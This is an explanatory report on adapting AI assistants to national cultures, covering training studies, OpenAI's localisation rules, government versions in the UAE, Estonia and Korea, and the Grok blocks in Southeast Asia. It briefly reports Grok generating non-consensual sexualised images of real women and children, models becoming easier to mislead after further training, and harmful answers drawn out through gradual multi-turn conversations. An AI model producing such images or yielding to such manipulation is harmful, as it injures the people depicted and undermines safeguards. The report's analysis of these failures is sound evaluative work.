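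Even after training, no model answered more than 79 per cent correctly when the prompt gave only the country, well below what the untrained models achieved when the prompt stated the norm. If a company already knows which custom its assistant gets wrong, a line in the system prompt is likely to fix the error more reliably than training, and for much less money.

#### Labelling the training data by culture

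One possible reason models make poor use of what they know is that little of their later training involves culture. *The Culture Funnel* (Sahu, Mofakhami and colleagues, 2026) used a model to label 5.6 million examples from ten datasets. It found cultural content in 65 per cent of the web text used for the first stage of training, in 12 and 18 per cent of two post-training sets, and in less than 1 per cent of a set that teaches reasoning. The web sample heavily overrepresented small languages, so the true drop may be smaller.

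The researchers tried two ways of using the labels. In the first, they further trained a finished 3.35-billion-parameter model on only the cultural part of a dataset, about 15 per cent of the data. Accuracy rose by 0.2 points on etiquette but fell by 0.8 points on everyday cultural knowledge and by 5 points on mathematics.

Keeping all the data and attaching the labels to it worked better. The labels described things such as the place and the kind of cultural content, and during training they appeared both in the prompt and at the start of the answer. The researchers removed them from half the prompts so that the model had to learn to supply them itself. Accuracy was 8 points higher on etiquette and 6 points higher on a test of social bias than with the same training without labels, with no loss in mathematics. Accuracy on everyday cultural knowledge was 1 point lower, so the labels seem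 to help a model use what it knows without teaching it new facts.

The gain may not come from the cultural labels alone, because the researchers also labelled each example's subject, language and task. The cultural labels are the least reliable, since human annotators often disagreed about which kind of culture, if any, an example contained.

#### Training on preferred answers

Developers can also show a model two answers to the same question and train it towards the better one. In *Navigating the Cultural Kaleidoscope* (2025), Banerjee, Layek and colleagues did this for 11 cultures, which they defined by language. Most of the questions were hostile, such as one asking how Bengalis exploit the poor. Each pair contained either a safe answer and a harmful one, or two safe answers, one better than the other.

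They compared two training methods, direct preference optimisation (DPO) and ORPO. DPO makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one. ORPO combines ordinary training on the preferred answer with a penalty on the rejected one. The table shows how often the models gave harmful answers to single questions. The "shared" questions were the same for every culture, and the "local" ones were each written for one culture.

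| Model and questions | Before | After DPO | After ORPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, shared | 17.7% | 14.7% | 3.1% |
| Mistral, local | 72.0% | 38.7% | 2.4% |
| Llama 2, shared | 36.1% | 11.6% | 1.2% |
| Llama 2, local | 35.0% | 14.1% | 2.2% |
| Phi, shared | 9.3% | 32.6% | 3.1% |
| Phi, local | 35.6% | 56.4% | 2.4% |

The paper's headline result, a fall from 71.96 to 3.07 per cent for Mistral, compares the local questions before training with the shared ones afterwards. The falls are still large when the same set of questions is used before and after. But DPO made Phi considerably worse on both sets, even though the same data improved the other two models. A company therefore can't assume that training a model on good local data will make it work well in that country.

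These percentages also measure something narrower than cultural fit. A model that refuses to insult Bengalis may still be unable to describe a Bengali wedding. A model could even reach zero by refusing every question, but that is less likely here because GPT-4 rated the ORPO models' answers as very helpful.

### Rewarding answers that match the majority

*CultureRL* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) used reinforcement learning to teach a small version of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 the majority views of nine countries. In this method, the model writes several answers to a question, a scoring program rates them, and training makes the higher-rated ones more likely.

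They took 62 World Values Survey questions whose most common answer differed between countries, and turned each country's most common answer into a statement. Turkey's statement on work, for instance, is that work should always come first, even if that means less spare time. GPT-4o mini then compared each of the model's answers with the relevant statements. An answer scored +1 if it supported any of them, −1 if it contradicted any, and 0 if it did neither.

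The table shows how closely the models' answers matched the survey, averaged over the nine countries from the published results. A score of 100 would mean a model's answers were distributed exactly like the population's.

| Training | A separate model for each country | One model for all nine |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.5 | 72.5 |
| On examples | 75.9 | 79.5 |
| With the cultural reward | 79.5 | 82.8 |

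The largest gain was for Iraq, from 70.8 to 86.4 with its own model. But the researchers used the same survey for rewards and scoring, so the model was in effect trained on the test. Rewarding American views alone improved the fit with Americans by about 2 points, while rewarding the views of all nine countries improved it by 10. Iraqi views can't teach a model much about American ones, so the larger gain probably came partly from learning how to answer surveys rather than from learning national norms.

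A second questionnaire, based on a different theory of culture, gives better evidence. The models trained with the reward moved closer to the published scores for all nine countries. Zhao and colleagues also found that the scoring program matched human judgment on 81 per cent of 101 answers. All the answers concerned Chinese norms, so the program's accuracy for Iraq or Bangladesh is unknown.

### Building a model in the region

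Several countries are paying for their own models, partly hoping they will reflect local values. In *Fluent but Foreign*, Agarwal, Sitaram and colleagues (2026) tested whether six Indian models do this better than six global ones. The Indian models, which had 7 to 24 billion parameters, were Sarvam-M, Nanda, Krutrim-2, Airavata, Aryabhatta and Gajendra. The global ones included GPT-4o and versions of Llama, Gemma and Mistral.

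#### Values and opinions

The researchers placed all 12 models on the same map of values that Eren and colleagues used, and compared the models' distances from India with that of the United States. When they asked the questions in English without mentioning India, all six Indian models were farther from India than the United States is, so an average American's answers would have been a better guide to Indian values.

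This result depends on the prompt. Telling the models to answer as an average Indian moved the global ones about 20 per cent closer to India and the Indian ones about 6 per cent. Asking in Hindi moved the Indian models about 18 per cent closer. With some of these prompts, Sarvam-M came closer to India than the United States is, but Mistral 3.1, the French model it was built from, was closer still.

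Agarwal and colleagues also asked the models 94questions from the Pew Research Center's international surveys that Indians and Americans answer differently. In English, no Indian model leaned significantly towards Indian opinion, and Sarvam-M leaned towards American opinion by 22 per cent of the maximum possible. In Hindi, two Indian models leaned towards Indian opinion, by 7 and 4 per cent on the same scale.

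One survey question was whether military rule would be a good way to govern the country. Among Indians, 30 per cent said "very good" and 17 per cent "very bad", while 63 per cent of Americans said "very bad". Sarvam-M gave "very bad" a probability of 98 per cent, which fits neither population. A poor match with public opinion isn't always a fault, though, because many Indians would be alarmed by an assistant that recommended military rule on the grounds that a survey had found support for it.

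#### Knowledge and manners

Comparing an Indian model with the global model it was built on shows the effect of regional training more directly. The table shows the share of correct answers to multiple-choice questions about each country.

| Global model → Indian model | Questions about India | Questions about the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 → Gajendra | 57% → 45% | 69% → 59% |
| Llama 2 → Airavata | 57% → 52% | 69% → 70% |
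| Gemma → Aryabhatta | 50% → 53% | 82% → 74% |
| Mistral 3.1 → Sarvam-M | 81% → 79% | 92% → 87% |

There were only 46 questions about India, so Sarvam-M's two-point loss amounts to about one question. The paper marks the loss as statistically significant, but it is significant only if every repetition of a question counts as new evidence. The table is good evidence that the training didn't add much knowledge of India. It is weak evidence that the training destroyed any, except perhaps in Gajendra's case.

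Sarvam-M, a version of Mistral adapted for India, scored 35 per cent on 29 scenarios about Indian etiquette, while Mistral scored 61 per cent, a difference of seven or eight scenarios. In one scenario, a guest passes the salt with her left hand, which many Indians consider disrespectful. Mistral answered correctly, but Sarvam-M labelled the gesture acceptable.

Agarwal and colleagues think the training data is the cause. The developers of Nanda, Airavata and Gajendra machine-translated many of their examples from English and had little text by Hindi speakers to add. An example of how to ask the boss for a day off still gives American advice after translation. Krutrim-2 appears to be an exception, since an Indian company seems to have trained it from scratch, but it also leaned towards American opinion. The researchers did not test BharatGen's model, which learned from far more Indian text.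 A government can therefore conclude that adding translated data to a small global model is a poor way to get local values, but it can't tell from these results whether a large model trained mainly on local writing would do better.

### What adaptation can make worse

#### Treating everyone as the national average

Veselovsky and colleagues had five models write 30 short stories for each of 24 prompts, with and without a sentence saying where the user lived. Naming the country made all five models' stories more alike, though only slightly for GPT-4o. Another model, used as a judge, also rated them more stereotyped. Naming a country makes a model more likely to use the words that most often appear with it in print, so stories set in Turkey may mention tea and carpets more often.

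Web search can have a similar effect. In one test, Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues told Gemini that someone was "a fighter" and asked it to pick the person's nationality from four options or say it was unsure. The only right answer was that it was unsure, but Gemini picked the stereotyped nationality considerably more often with search than without.

*CultureRL* builds the majority view into the reward by deducting a point from an answer that contradicts it. One test question asked whether a person who has cut off their family should still pay for a relative's care home or funeral. The reward-trained model for Iraq replied that paying would be responsible because family is very important in Iraqi culture. The version trained on examples acknowledged that the user might feel conflicted and offered things to consider. Zhao and colleagues present the first reply as the better one, though a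 woman in Baghdad who has left a violent father would probably disagree. GPT-4o generally preferred the reward-trained models when given the list of majority views.

A developer may be able to avoid some of this by adjusting the model's internal state instead of its prompt. Veselovsky and colleagues recorded how that state changed when a question included local context, then added the average change while the model answered other questions. In a small Gemma model, this produced local answers that were as varied as before and less stereotyped than the answers it gave when the prompt named the country. The method requires access to the model's internal state, so a bank that rents a model from its developer could not use it.

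#### Losing abilities and safeguards

Further training changes parameters that the model also uses for other tasks, so it can damage abilities unrelated to culture, as the five-point loss in mathematics shows. It can also make the model easier to mislead. Llama's resistance to false norms fell from 17 to 6 per cent after Arif and colleagues trained it further.

These losses are avoidable. The models trained by Banerjee and colleagues kept almost the same scores on general tests of knowledge and mathematics. But a company that checks safety only with single questions can miss most of the harmful answers. Before any training, Phi gave harmful answers to 9 per cent of the shared questions when they were asked alone and to 35 per cent when a conversation led up to them gradually.

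#### Scoring better without conversing better

Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues asked nine people from each of ten countries to rate stories set in their country, which Gemini wrote with and without search. Although search improved the model's test scores, the ratings showed no detectable difference between the two sets of stories. Some stories clearly gained local detail from search, such as the names of Mexican dishes and games. But search also sometimes led the model to summarise a subject instead of telling a story, and raters marked those responses down, which may have hidden a small improvement.

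Agarwal and colleagues asked 115 Indians to write short pieces about a favourite food, festival and public figure, and an email asking their boss for a holiday. Some wrote alone, while others received suggestions from GPT-4o or Sarvam-M as they typed. Pieces written with GPT-4o scored 0.559 for similarity to the unaided writing, and those written with Sarvam-M scored 0.575, a very small difference.

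Sarvam-M's first suggestion for a food or public figure was not Indian 92 per cent of the time. When the researchers told it that the user was Indian, all its first suggestions were Indian, but the pieces written with its help were no closer to unaided Indian writing. It still produced phrases such as "spices that tell a story", which sound more like a travel brochure than a person describing their own meal. When one participant chose India's Independence Day as a favourite festival, Sarvam-M suggested celebrating it with a barbecue.

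### How a reviewer could recognise a real improvement

Suppose a company tells a review body that it has adapted its assistant to Kenya. The new version greets users in Swahili, quotes prices in shillings and mentions ugali, a maize dish. Users may welcome these changes, but the assistant could still be giving the same advice as before.

The reviewer could give the old and new versions the same requests, some where Kenyan norms differ from the assistant's default and some where they don't. A real improvement would change the advice mainly in the first group. Changes in the second group, such as a proverb added to instructions for unblocking a sink, are probably decoration.

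An editor could then remove the place names, dishes and proverbs from both versions' replies and show them to Kenyans who don't know which version wrote each reply. If they no longer prefer the new version, its advice hasn't improved. The editor should leave in forms of address and other courtesies, since these are often the norms being tested. The requests should be new, because the company may have trained the assistant on any public survey or test. The replies should be in the assistant's own words.

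The judges should include Kenyans of different regions, religions and ages, and some of the requests should come from people who don't follow the majority's customs. If the new version serves most users better but tells a Muslim family in Mombasa how to hold a church wedding, the average score will not show this mistake. The reviewer should also repeat the earlier tests of safety and general ability, in both Swahili and English, and include a few false customs in the prompts.

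The number of scenarios also affects how precise the score is. With 29 scenarios, the number used for Indian etiquette, a score of 50 per cent has a margin of error of about 18 points either way. With 400, the margin is about 5 points. Running the same 29 scenarios a hundred times would show how consistent the assistant is, but it would not make them a better sample of Kenyan life.

It may be most useful to compare an adapted assistant with the old version plus one sentence saying that the user is in Kenya. Mistral was closer to Indian values than the Indian model made from it, so a reviewer who had looked only at the Indian model would have credited the regional training for a match with Indian values that Mistral already had.

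## What may a localised variant change, and who decides?

The training that teaches an assistant how Kenyans address their elders could also teach it to leave out a minister's corruption trial, so a better score on Kenyan etiquette wouldn't mean that every change behind it was acceptable. In February 2026 OpenAI published rules on what it will and won't change for a country. The rules are fairly strict for the public version of ChatGPT and much looser for versions that governments and other organisations run.

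### What OpenAI's rules allow

A few limits apply everywhere, including to versions made under OpenAI for Countries, the company's programme for working with governments. For example, OpenAI says it won't let its models enable persecution or mass surveillance, or let anyone use them to manipulate people on a large scale or erode participation in civic life.

The other promises cover only products OpenAI offers directly to consumers, such as ChatGPT. In those products, localisation may affect language or tone but "cannot change the substance or balance of facts presented". If the law requires OpenAI to leave something out, it must tell the user in each reply what type of information is missing and why, without revealing the information. It must also identify anything it has added to the reply.

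The policy summarises the Model Spec, which is more exact. In its October 2025 version, OpenAI wrote that localisation of consumer products "should never override any principles above the 'guideline' level", "except as it relates to legal compliance". OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describe updates to the Spec in December 2025 and August 2026, but neither description mentions localisation. The October 2026 rewrite may have changed the clause.

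The exception for legal compliance matters because governments write the laws. Under the policy, OpenAI should refuse if a labour ministry asks it to stop ChatGPT from discussing a strike, but it may comply if parliament then bans that discussion. The Spec requires compliance to be consistent with the rules that apply everywhere, and the assistant must "avoid undermining users' ability to form informed opinions". But some censorship laws exist to stop people from forming informed opinions about their rulers, and the clause doesn't specify when OpenAI would refuse to obey one. It also doesn't require the law to meet the rights floor.

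OpenAI's staff decide the rules. According to OpenAI, anyone at the company can propose a change to the Spec, and people from several departments approve the final text. The company collects feedback from the public but doesn't have to follow it.

### The Estonian version for students

When OpenAI published the policy, it was already piloting a localised ChatGPT for students in Estonia that drew on the local curriculum and teaching methods. By June 2026, the country had given nearly 20,000 tenth and eleventh graders free access to ChatGPT as part of a national experiment, according to PCWPlus' *Ingyenes ChatGPT hozzáférést biztosít húszezer diáknak Észtország*. *Un ChatGPT que fa preguntes, l'estratègia d'Estònia* (Fàbregas Gomis, 2026) described a question-asking version that upper secondary schools had tried.

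Useful localisation involves more than changes to "language or tone". For example, an assistant that responds to a homework question with another question deliberately gives the student less than the ordinary ChatGPT would. Few people would object, since a good teacher does the same.

ITI, the student learning app of Estonia's AI Leap programme, had a poor early reception. *OpenAI 교육 AI 보고서* (2026), a Korean summary of a report OpenAI published in November, says that 182 respondents rated the app 3.07 out of 5. Its net promoter score, the percentage of enthusiasts minus the percentage of critics, was −27.5. These scores don't show whether people disliked the Estonian material, the way the app taught or something unrelated, such as its speed. OpenAI cautions that satisfaction and usage aren't evidence of learning, and results on learning are still to come. It advises governments to commission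 independent evaluations that the supplier can't refuse.

Estonia's AI Leap has also published an overview of an independent risk analysis by the University of Tartu's Centre for Ethics, which examined the learning app together with teaching practice, school culture, data use and the role of technology partners. The analysis lists problems that could arise, without predicting that they will.

This outside scrutiny matters because OpenAI's consumer promises may not protect Estonian students. The pilot is part of ChatGPT Edu, which OpenAI sells to schools and universities. The Model Spec encourages administrators of organisations' ChatGPT subscriptions to follow the consumer principles but doesn't require it. Estonian law and public debate would probably be a bigger obstacle than OpenAI's policy to anyone who wanted to slant the history lessons.

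### The version for the UAE government

On the day OpenAI published its policy, Semafor's *OpenAI in talks with Abu Dhabi's G42 to create specialized ChatGPT version* (Albergotti, 2026) reported that OpenAI was developing a ChatGPT with G42 for the United Arab Emirates. It also said that the country's government would use the chatbot and that it might come with restrictions on content. One unnamed person who had worked on the project said the UAE hoped the chatbot would project a political line consistent with the monarchy's. The details weren't settled at the time, and this single account of what the customer wanted doesn't show that OpenAI agreed.

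This version does not appear to have launched publicly, but OpenAI's work in the country has grown. On 2 November 2026 it signed four agreements in Abu Dhabi (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI Abu Dhabi deals put AI to work on permits and investments*). Under one, its models help officials check applications for permits and certificates against government rules, starting with food imports. Officials make the final decision and can trace each assessment to the rule behind it. A senior Abu Dhabi official said the partnership had begun early in the year (Essaid, 2026, *OpenAI deal to cut Abu Dhabi government processing times*). The permit system may have come out of the talks that Semafor reported, but the timing alone doesn't establish that.

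A political line would matter little in a tool that checks paperwork for imported cheese. It could matter more under another of the November agreements, in which OpenAI and Inception42, a G42 subsidiary, will bring OpenAI's models to government, businesses and schools in the UAE for five years. If they tuned a version to suit ministries and then reused it in classrooms, it would reach people who have far less choice about using it.

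#### Which promises would bind it

The table applies OpenAI's promises to the ordinary ChatGPT and to a version for officials.

| Promise | ChatGPT for the public | A version run for a government |
|---|---|---|
| No persecution, mass surveillance or large-scale manipulation | Binding | Binding |
| Localisation leaves the substance and balance of facts alone | Binding, except for legal compliance | Encouraged |
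| Easy access to safety-critical information | Binding | Encouraged |
| A notice when the law has led to an omission | Binding | Unclear |

A government would almost certainly get its version through OpenAI's developer interface or an organisation's subscription. For both, the Model Spec encourages the consumer principles but does not require them.

Notices are a harder case because OpenAI's February policy lists them among the consumer promises, but the Spec also includes them in a general rule on obeying local law. That rule is at the system level, so a ministry couldn't override it with its own instructions, although OpenAI could.

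Even if the rule applies, it covers only omissions that the law requires. Suppose a ministry writes in its system prompt that the assistant shouldn't discuss the royal succession. No law requires this omission, so the rule on legal notices doesn't apply. In one of the Spec's examples, the deploying company allows only metric units and a user asks for a distance in miles. The assistant should mention that it can't answer in miles before giving kilometres. This suggests that it should also tell an official who asks about the succession that it can't discuss it. But if the ministry tells the assistant to emphasise the monarchy's achievements, it never has to refuse anything, and the official gets no hint that the instruction exists.

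The Spec tells models to be objective by default and to give significant views a fair hearing. An organisation can override this default with an explicit instruction. OpenAI argues that requiring an explicit instruction keeps the change visible. That is true when the user writes the instruction, but not when a ministry puts it in a system prompt that its staff can't see. OpenAI promises never to use system messages to intentionally compromise objectivity in ChatGPT and its other consumer products, but that promise doesn't cover a government version.

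Under the rules that apply everywhere, a one-sided account of politics given to every official in the country could count as large-scale manipulation, but the policy doesn't define the term. A separate rule in the Spec, which nobody can override, bans political persuasion aimed at a particular person or group but allows it for a broad audience. That rule would prohibit an assistant from tailoring praise of the monarchy to young women from poor families, but would probably allow it to praise the monarchy to everyone.

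So OpenAI's published rules would probably allow it to build an assistant with the political line that Semafor's source described. OpenAI would also interpret those rules itself, and it has a financial interest in how it does so. MGX, an investment company that G42 backs, bought shares in OpenAI in October 2025, and Albergotti noted that the UAE might be important again as OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, tried to raise another $50 billion.

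Some uses of an official line are harmless. A press officer who asks for a draft speech expects it to support government policy, just as a bank's press officer expects a draft to support the bank. But an official who asks whether a protest took place last week wants to know the answer and isn't speaking for anyone. OpenAI could write this distinction into its rules for government versions. The assistant could take the official position when writing in the ministry's name, but would have to be as balanced as the public version when answering a question.

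### Can tone change without changing substance?

OpenAI's policy assumes that a company can adapt an assistant's tone and leave the facts alone. Suppose an official in an invented monarchy asks whether the elected council can stop a new law. The global version answers:

> No. The council can object, but the king can pass the law anyway. Supporters say this has kept the country stable. Critics say it leaves citizens without a real voice, and several people who campaigned to change it are in prison.

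The localised version answers:

> The council advises His Majesty on every new law and brings him the concerns of each district. His Majesty then makes the final decision. Supporters say this partnership has kept the country stable.

Everything in the second answer could be true. "His Majesty" is a matter of tone, and the global version could have used it without losing any information. Leaving out the critics and prisoners is a matter of balance. Leaving out the "No" is harder to classify, because a careful reader can work out that the council has no veto, but someone in a hurry may think that it shares power with the king.

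A reviewer could test this by showing each answer to a different group and asking both groups whether the council can stop a law and whether anyone objects to the arrangement. If readers of the localised answer make more mistakes, the company has changed more than the tone.

Separating the two is harder when a single word carries a judgment. A report has to call the people in a square something, and "rioters" implies different conduct from "protesters". The Model Spec handles one such case fairly well, with a model answer about the jirga, a council of elders that settles disputes in parts of Afghanistan and Pakistan. The answer explains why communities value jirgas and mentions that some rulings have been criticised on human rights grounds. The Spec's example of a bad answer suggests replacing jirgas with modern courts. By this standard, an assistant can show respect for an institution and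 still report criticism of it.

The Decoder's *OpenAI's UAE deal with G42 shows AI models are cultural products* argues that even small changes to cultural narratives can have lasting effects, because the text that models generate spreads widely. The article is a short comment without measurements, but its concern is a reason to test for subtle differences as well as outright omissions.

Another weakness of the rule against changing the balance of facts is that it treats the global version's balance as correct. If that version describes a colonial war mainly from the work of British historians, a variant for Kenya that added Kenyan historians' findings would change the balance and improve the account. Read strictly, OpenAI's policy forbids this. The Model Spec contains a better standard, which is to give each view attention in proportion to how widely people accept it and how strong the evidence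 for it is. A reviewer could apply that standard to both versions and would sometimes find that the global one does worse.

### What notices about missing content can do

Albergotti reported that OpenAI planned to keep the global ChatGPT available in the UAE, adapt it to local law and tell users when a restriction applied. He gave the example of a country that bans the promotion of LGBTQ+ content, where someone asking about gay rights might get a message that the request violates the law.

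Telling the user that there is more to know is much better than giving him a vague answer that he thinks is complete, because he can then look for the rest elsewhere. But the wording in this example could do harm. A law against promoting something doesn't necessarily make it illegal to ask about it, and a nineteen-year-old who reads that his question broke the law may be too frightened to ask a doctor or a friend. It would be more accurate to tell him that a named law limits what this service can provide in his country, which would make it clear that the restriction falls on the company.

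OpenAI promises to say what type of information it has removed and why. The Oversight Board wants companies to name the country and the restriction too, which would let a lawyer check whether the law requires the omission. This check is useful because companies tend to read censorship laws broadly when a mistake could lose them access to a market.

A government might also ban the notice. The Model Spec requires the assistant to obey local law and to tell users about omissions, but it doesn't specify which duty takes priority if a law forbids telling them. OpenAI could at least publish the number of notices it shows in each country and the laws behind them, so that a sudden fall in one country would be a warning sign.

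Notices work best for deletions. In the elected council example, the localised assistant could tell users that it had removed information about prisoners. It is hard to imagine a notice that would disclose wording that makes a partnership sound more equal than it is.

### South Korea's choice to build

A government can avoid negotiating with OpenAI by commissioning its own assistant. On 13 July 2026 South Korea's Ministry of Science and ICT invited bids for a free, unlimited chatbot for all 52 million residents and required at least 50 per cent domestic models. *South Korea will give all 52 million citizens free AI access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the programme also includes an agent that finds public benefits people can claim and files the applications. The ministry planned a trial version for September and a full launch by the end of the year, and the programme runs through 2030.

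With a domestic model, Korean developers can choose the training data, hire Korean raters and decide how an assistant should address a company director. A foreign company can't withdraw the model or change its defaults overnight. The requirement also allows foreign models, so Korea could end up using both.

Building a model at home doesn't guarantee that it will fit local norms better. The Indian models in the earlier tests often matched Indian opinion and etiquette no better than foreign models did, so the ministry should test whether the Korean models follow Korean norms. Most countries also have fewer options than South Korea. OpenAI says that only a small number can develop the most advanced models. It has a commercial interest in saying so because it sells the alternative, but Albergotti goes further and says that only the United States and China can. However, a country may not need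 the most advanced model for a chatbot that helps people claim housing benefit.

A country that builds its own model also loses whatever protection a foreign company's rules provide. If a Korean ministry wanted the national chatbot to play down a scandal, OpenAI's policy would not apply, and Korean courts, journalists and voters would have to stop it. They are well placed to do so, but in a country without independent courts, a national assistant could follow the government's line unchallenged.

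A state assistant that files benefit claims needs a good deal of information about the person it is helping, perhaps including her income and health. She may then hesitate to ask the same assistant how to organise a protest, even if the ministry never reads her conversations. Separating the chatbot from the benefits agent, with no shared memory, would reduce this worry.

### How much say should a government have?

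Governments have a good claim to influence the versions they pay for. A ministry knows its own procedures and answers for the letters its staff send. If it has no say, OpenAI makes the decisions instead, which doesn't make them neutral. OpenAI says that governments consistently ask for AI they can build with the company, not just a translation. A separate government version also keeps that government's restrictions from affecting users elsewhere.

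The objection is that a government is a poor judge of what people should know about the government. It can tell an assistant what the customs rules are, and everyone gains from having them right, but it also has an interest in how the assistant describes last year's arrests. A localised version can also spread beyond the officials it was made for, first to pupils and then to anyone who uses a public service, and each step may look small to the people who approve it.

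Albergotti expects governments to find AI harder to control than social media, because users can trick a model into ignoring its restrictions or run an open one on their own phones. These workarounds help people who know they are missing something. But a slanted assistant does the most harm to people who don't suspect it, and they have no reason to look for another.

OpenAI's rules also bind only OpenAI. A government that it turns down could go to another developer or adapt an open model, so the ministry might still get an assistant that follows the political line. That weakens the case for refusing, but not by much, since people are most likely to trust the most capable assistants.

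A government's say should therefore depend on the subject and on whether users can switch to another assistant. A government can reasonably decide how an assistant addresses the public in official letters, which procedures it explains and, within limits, which curriculum it teaches. It should have very little influence over what the assistant says about the government's own conduct. The Model Spec says users can always turn to OpenAI's consumer products for a transparent experience. An Emirati official can do that at home, but not at work if her ministry blocks every other assistant, and neither can a pupil whose school provides only one.

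OpenAI could make its government versions of ChatGPT easier to judge while continuing to offer them. In March 2026 it released Model Spec Evals, a set of test scenarios meant to cover as much of the Model Spec as possible. It could run these scenarios on each government version and on ordinary ChatGPT, in both Arabic and English for the UAE. It could then publish the differences and list the changes each government requested. The existing scenarios probably contain little about Emirati politics, so someone independent of both OpenAI and the government would have to write more.

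## When should an assistant's use be restricted in a country?

If a company can't or won't adapt its assistant to a country, the government can restrict the assistant's use there. A restriction usually takes effect sooner than a localised variant and doesn't need the company's agreement. But people who had no complaint about the assistant also lose some use of it, and how much they lose depends on the kind of restriction.

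### From a notice to a suspension

A notice barely restricts an assistant's use. Since 2 August 2026, for example, chatbots in the EU have had to tell users that they are dealing with AI, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). A similar notice could warn a Mexican employee that an answer about dismissal may describe another country's law. Notices suit risks to the user, who can act on the warning, but they don't protect other people, such as a woman whose photograph a stranger is using an assistant to alter.

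A company can also switch off a single function. Harmless users, such as a shop that edits pictures of its own models in its swimwear, lose that function but keep the rest of the assistant. This works for image editing because it is a separate tool, but a company can't simply switch off an assistant's habit of calling Korean directors by their first names.

Limits by age or sector block more uses. Fortune (2026) reported that Australia and Malaysia both banned under-16s from social media in 2025, and that Meta closed 550,000 accounts to comply with the Australian ban. Under a similar limit on assistants, a fifteen-year-old would lose help with algebra, and adults might have to show identity papers to prove their age. A sector limit, such as barring assistants from deciding benefit claims, doesn't affect private use, but some claimants may wait longer for a decision.

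A company or a court can withhold particular content in one country and leave it available elsewhere. People in that country may never learn what they are missing. Losing a rude limerick matters little, but many people would rather lose the image editor than news of a politician's arrest. The order of restrictions from light to heavy is therefore only approximate.

A suspension cuts off the whole assistant, even for a shopkeeper who only uses it to translate invoices.

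### How three countries blocked Grok

xAI's assistant, Grok, runs inside the social media platform X and also has its own app. In 2025 xAI gave it an image generator with a "spicy mode" for adult content. Users then had Grok put real women, and some children, into bikinis or sexual poses. Analyses by the New York Times and the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, found that it made at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women in late December and January, according to Dataconomy.

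Malaysia's communications regulator, the MCMC, wrote to X and xAI on 3 and 8 January 2026, demanding effective safeguards. X replied on 7 and 9 January with measures that relied mainly on users reporting images. The regulator called this "insufficient to prevent harm or ensure legal compliance", as quoted in The Star's *MCMC blocks Grok AI chatbot over sexually explicit content* (2026).

The objection was sound, because a company that waited for reports would have missed nearly all the harmful images. A user can report an image only after Grok has made it, and the woman in it may never see it. By 22 January the regulator had recorded only 17 reports or complaints about Grok, including police reports and one it had filed itself, according to The Vibes' *Govt implements temporary ban on AI Grok to protect vulnerable groups* (2026).

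X had also limited image generation to paying users, but TechSpot reported that this only stopped free users from making public requests to the Grok account. Image editing still worked on X's desktop site and in its app, and the separate Grok app hadn't changed.

Three governments then blocked Grok.

| Country | Blocked | Restored | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indonesia | 10 January | 1 February, conditionally | 22 days |
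| Malaysia | 11 January | 23 January | 12 days |
| Philippines | 16 January | 21 January | 5 days |

Sources differ on some of these dates. The Lowy Institute dates the Philippine ban to 15 January, when the government announced it. ContentAsia's *Malaysia, Philippines, Indonesia lift Grok block* (2026) says the ban ended on 21 January, but Manila Bulletin (2026) reported that officials still had to meet xAI to settle the timing. ContentAsia also wrongly reported on 26 January that Indonesia had restored access. The minister responsible said that evening that Grok remained blocked, according to Bernama's *Indonesia Maintains Block On AI Chatbot Grok Pending Compliance* (2026).

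Malaysia's communications minister told Bernama (2026) that the country's block covered only Grok, not the rest of X. All three blocks were incomplete, like most blocks of online services.

X announced two measures on 14 January, according to DW. The Grok account would no longer edit images of real people in revealing clothing for any user in any country. X would also stop users from generating images of real people in bikinis or underwear, but only in countries where this is illegal. Separately, X told an Irish minister that it had disabled Grok's undressing function on the platform worldwide, according to Ireland's Department of Enterprise.

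The blocks may have hastened these changes, but they weren't the only pressure on X. That same week, the British regulator Ofcom began an investigation that could lead to a large fine (Ng and Tarigan, 2026, *Grok blocked in Malaysia and Indonesia as sexual deepfake scandal builds*). The Philippine block can't have prompted X's announcement, because the block began two days later.

#### What the company promised

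Indonesia restored access to Grok after X committed in writing to technical safeguards, tighter limits on access to high-risk features and stricter internal policies, according to the Indonesian National Police's *Ministry Normalizes Grok AI Access Following X Corp’s Compliance Commitment* (2026). The Jakarta Post's *Indonesia lets Grok resume, lifting ban over sexualised images* (2026) quotes a senior official who called the commitment "the basis for evaluation, not the end of the supervision process". Hürriyet Daily News' *Indonesia lets Grok back online under tight supervision* reported that Indonesian authorities said they would test X's measures themselves and could suspend Grok again if they found violations.

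Malaysia's communications minister met X's representatives on 21 January and told Parliament the next day that people could no longer use Grok to make sexually explicit images. The regulator lifted the block on 23 January after confirming that X had added safety measures (Wong, 2026, *MCMC lifts restriction on Grok after X implements additional safety measures*). The regulator didn't specify the measures, The Jakarta Post noted, but promised to keep monitoring Grok and to deal firmly with any breach of the law.

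The Philippine authorities did a technical assessment, and a cybercrime official said they had checked xAI's safeguards and were satisfied. According to Marketech APAC, the authorities would keep monitoring whether xAI followed its self-regulation measures. None of the three governments appears to have published a test that outsiders could repeat.

### Which part rested on a local norm

The case against sexual images of people who haven't consented didn't depend on Indonesian, Malaysian or Philippine custom. Britain was moving to criminalise tools for making them, South Korea had banned producing or watching deepfake pornography in 2024, and officials in India, France and the EU had also criticised Grok. Elon Musk, who owns X, objected to state power, calling the British government "fascist" and accusing it of trying to stifle free speech, but X still restricted the function. The Lowy Institute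 says other conservative or religious societies faced similar harms without acting as aggressively, so religion is a poor explanation for the blocks.

Local standards of decency played some part in Malaysia's decision to block Grok. The Malaysian regulator complained of "obscene" and "indecent" images as well as non-consensual ones, in a statement quoted by Berry (2026) in *Malaysia, Indonesia block Grok AI bot over explicit images*. An image can be obscene even if everyone in it agreed to it. But the non-consensual images were enough to justify acting.

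xAI went further in its promise to the Philippines, saying it would modify Grok for the local market, including the "total exclusion of pornographic content", according to SpaceDaily's *Indonesia says it will restore access to Musk's Grok chatbot* (2026). That exclusion covers pictures of invented adults and of real adults who have consented. Many countries allow these and others don't, so this promise does rest on a local norm. In effect, xAI agreed to a localised variant in a few days while the service was down.

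The Philippines may have good reasons to exclude all pornography, but they differ from the reasons for the block, which concerned the harm that altered photographs do to the women in them. A picture of an invented adult has no such victim, so a government would have to justify excluding it on grounds of public morals or the protection of children.

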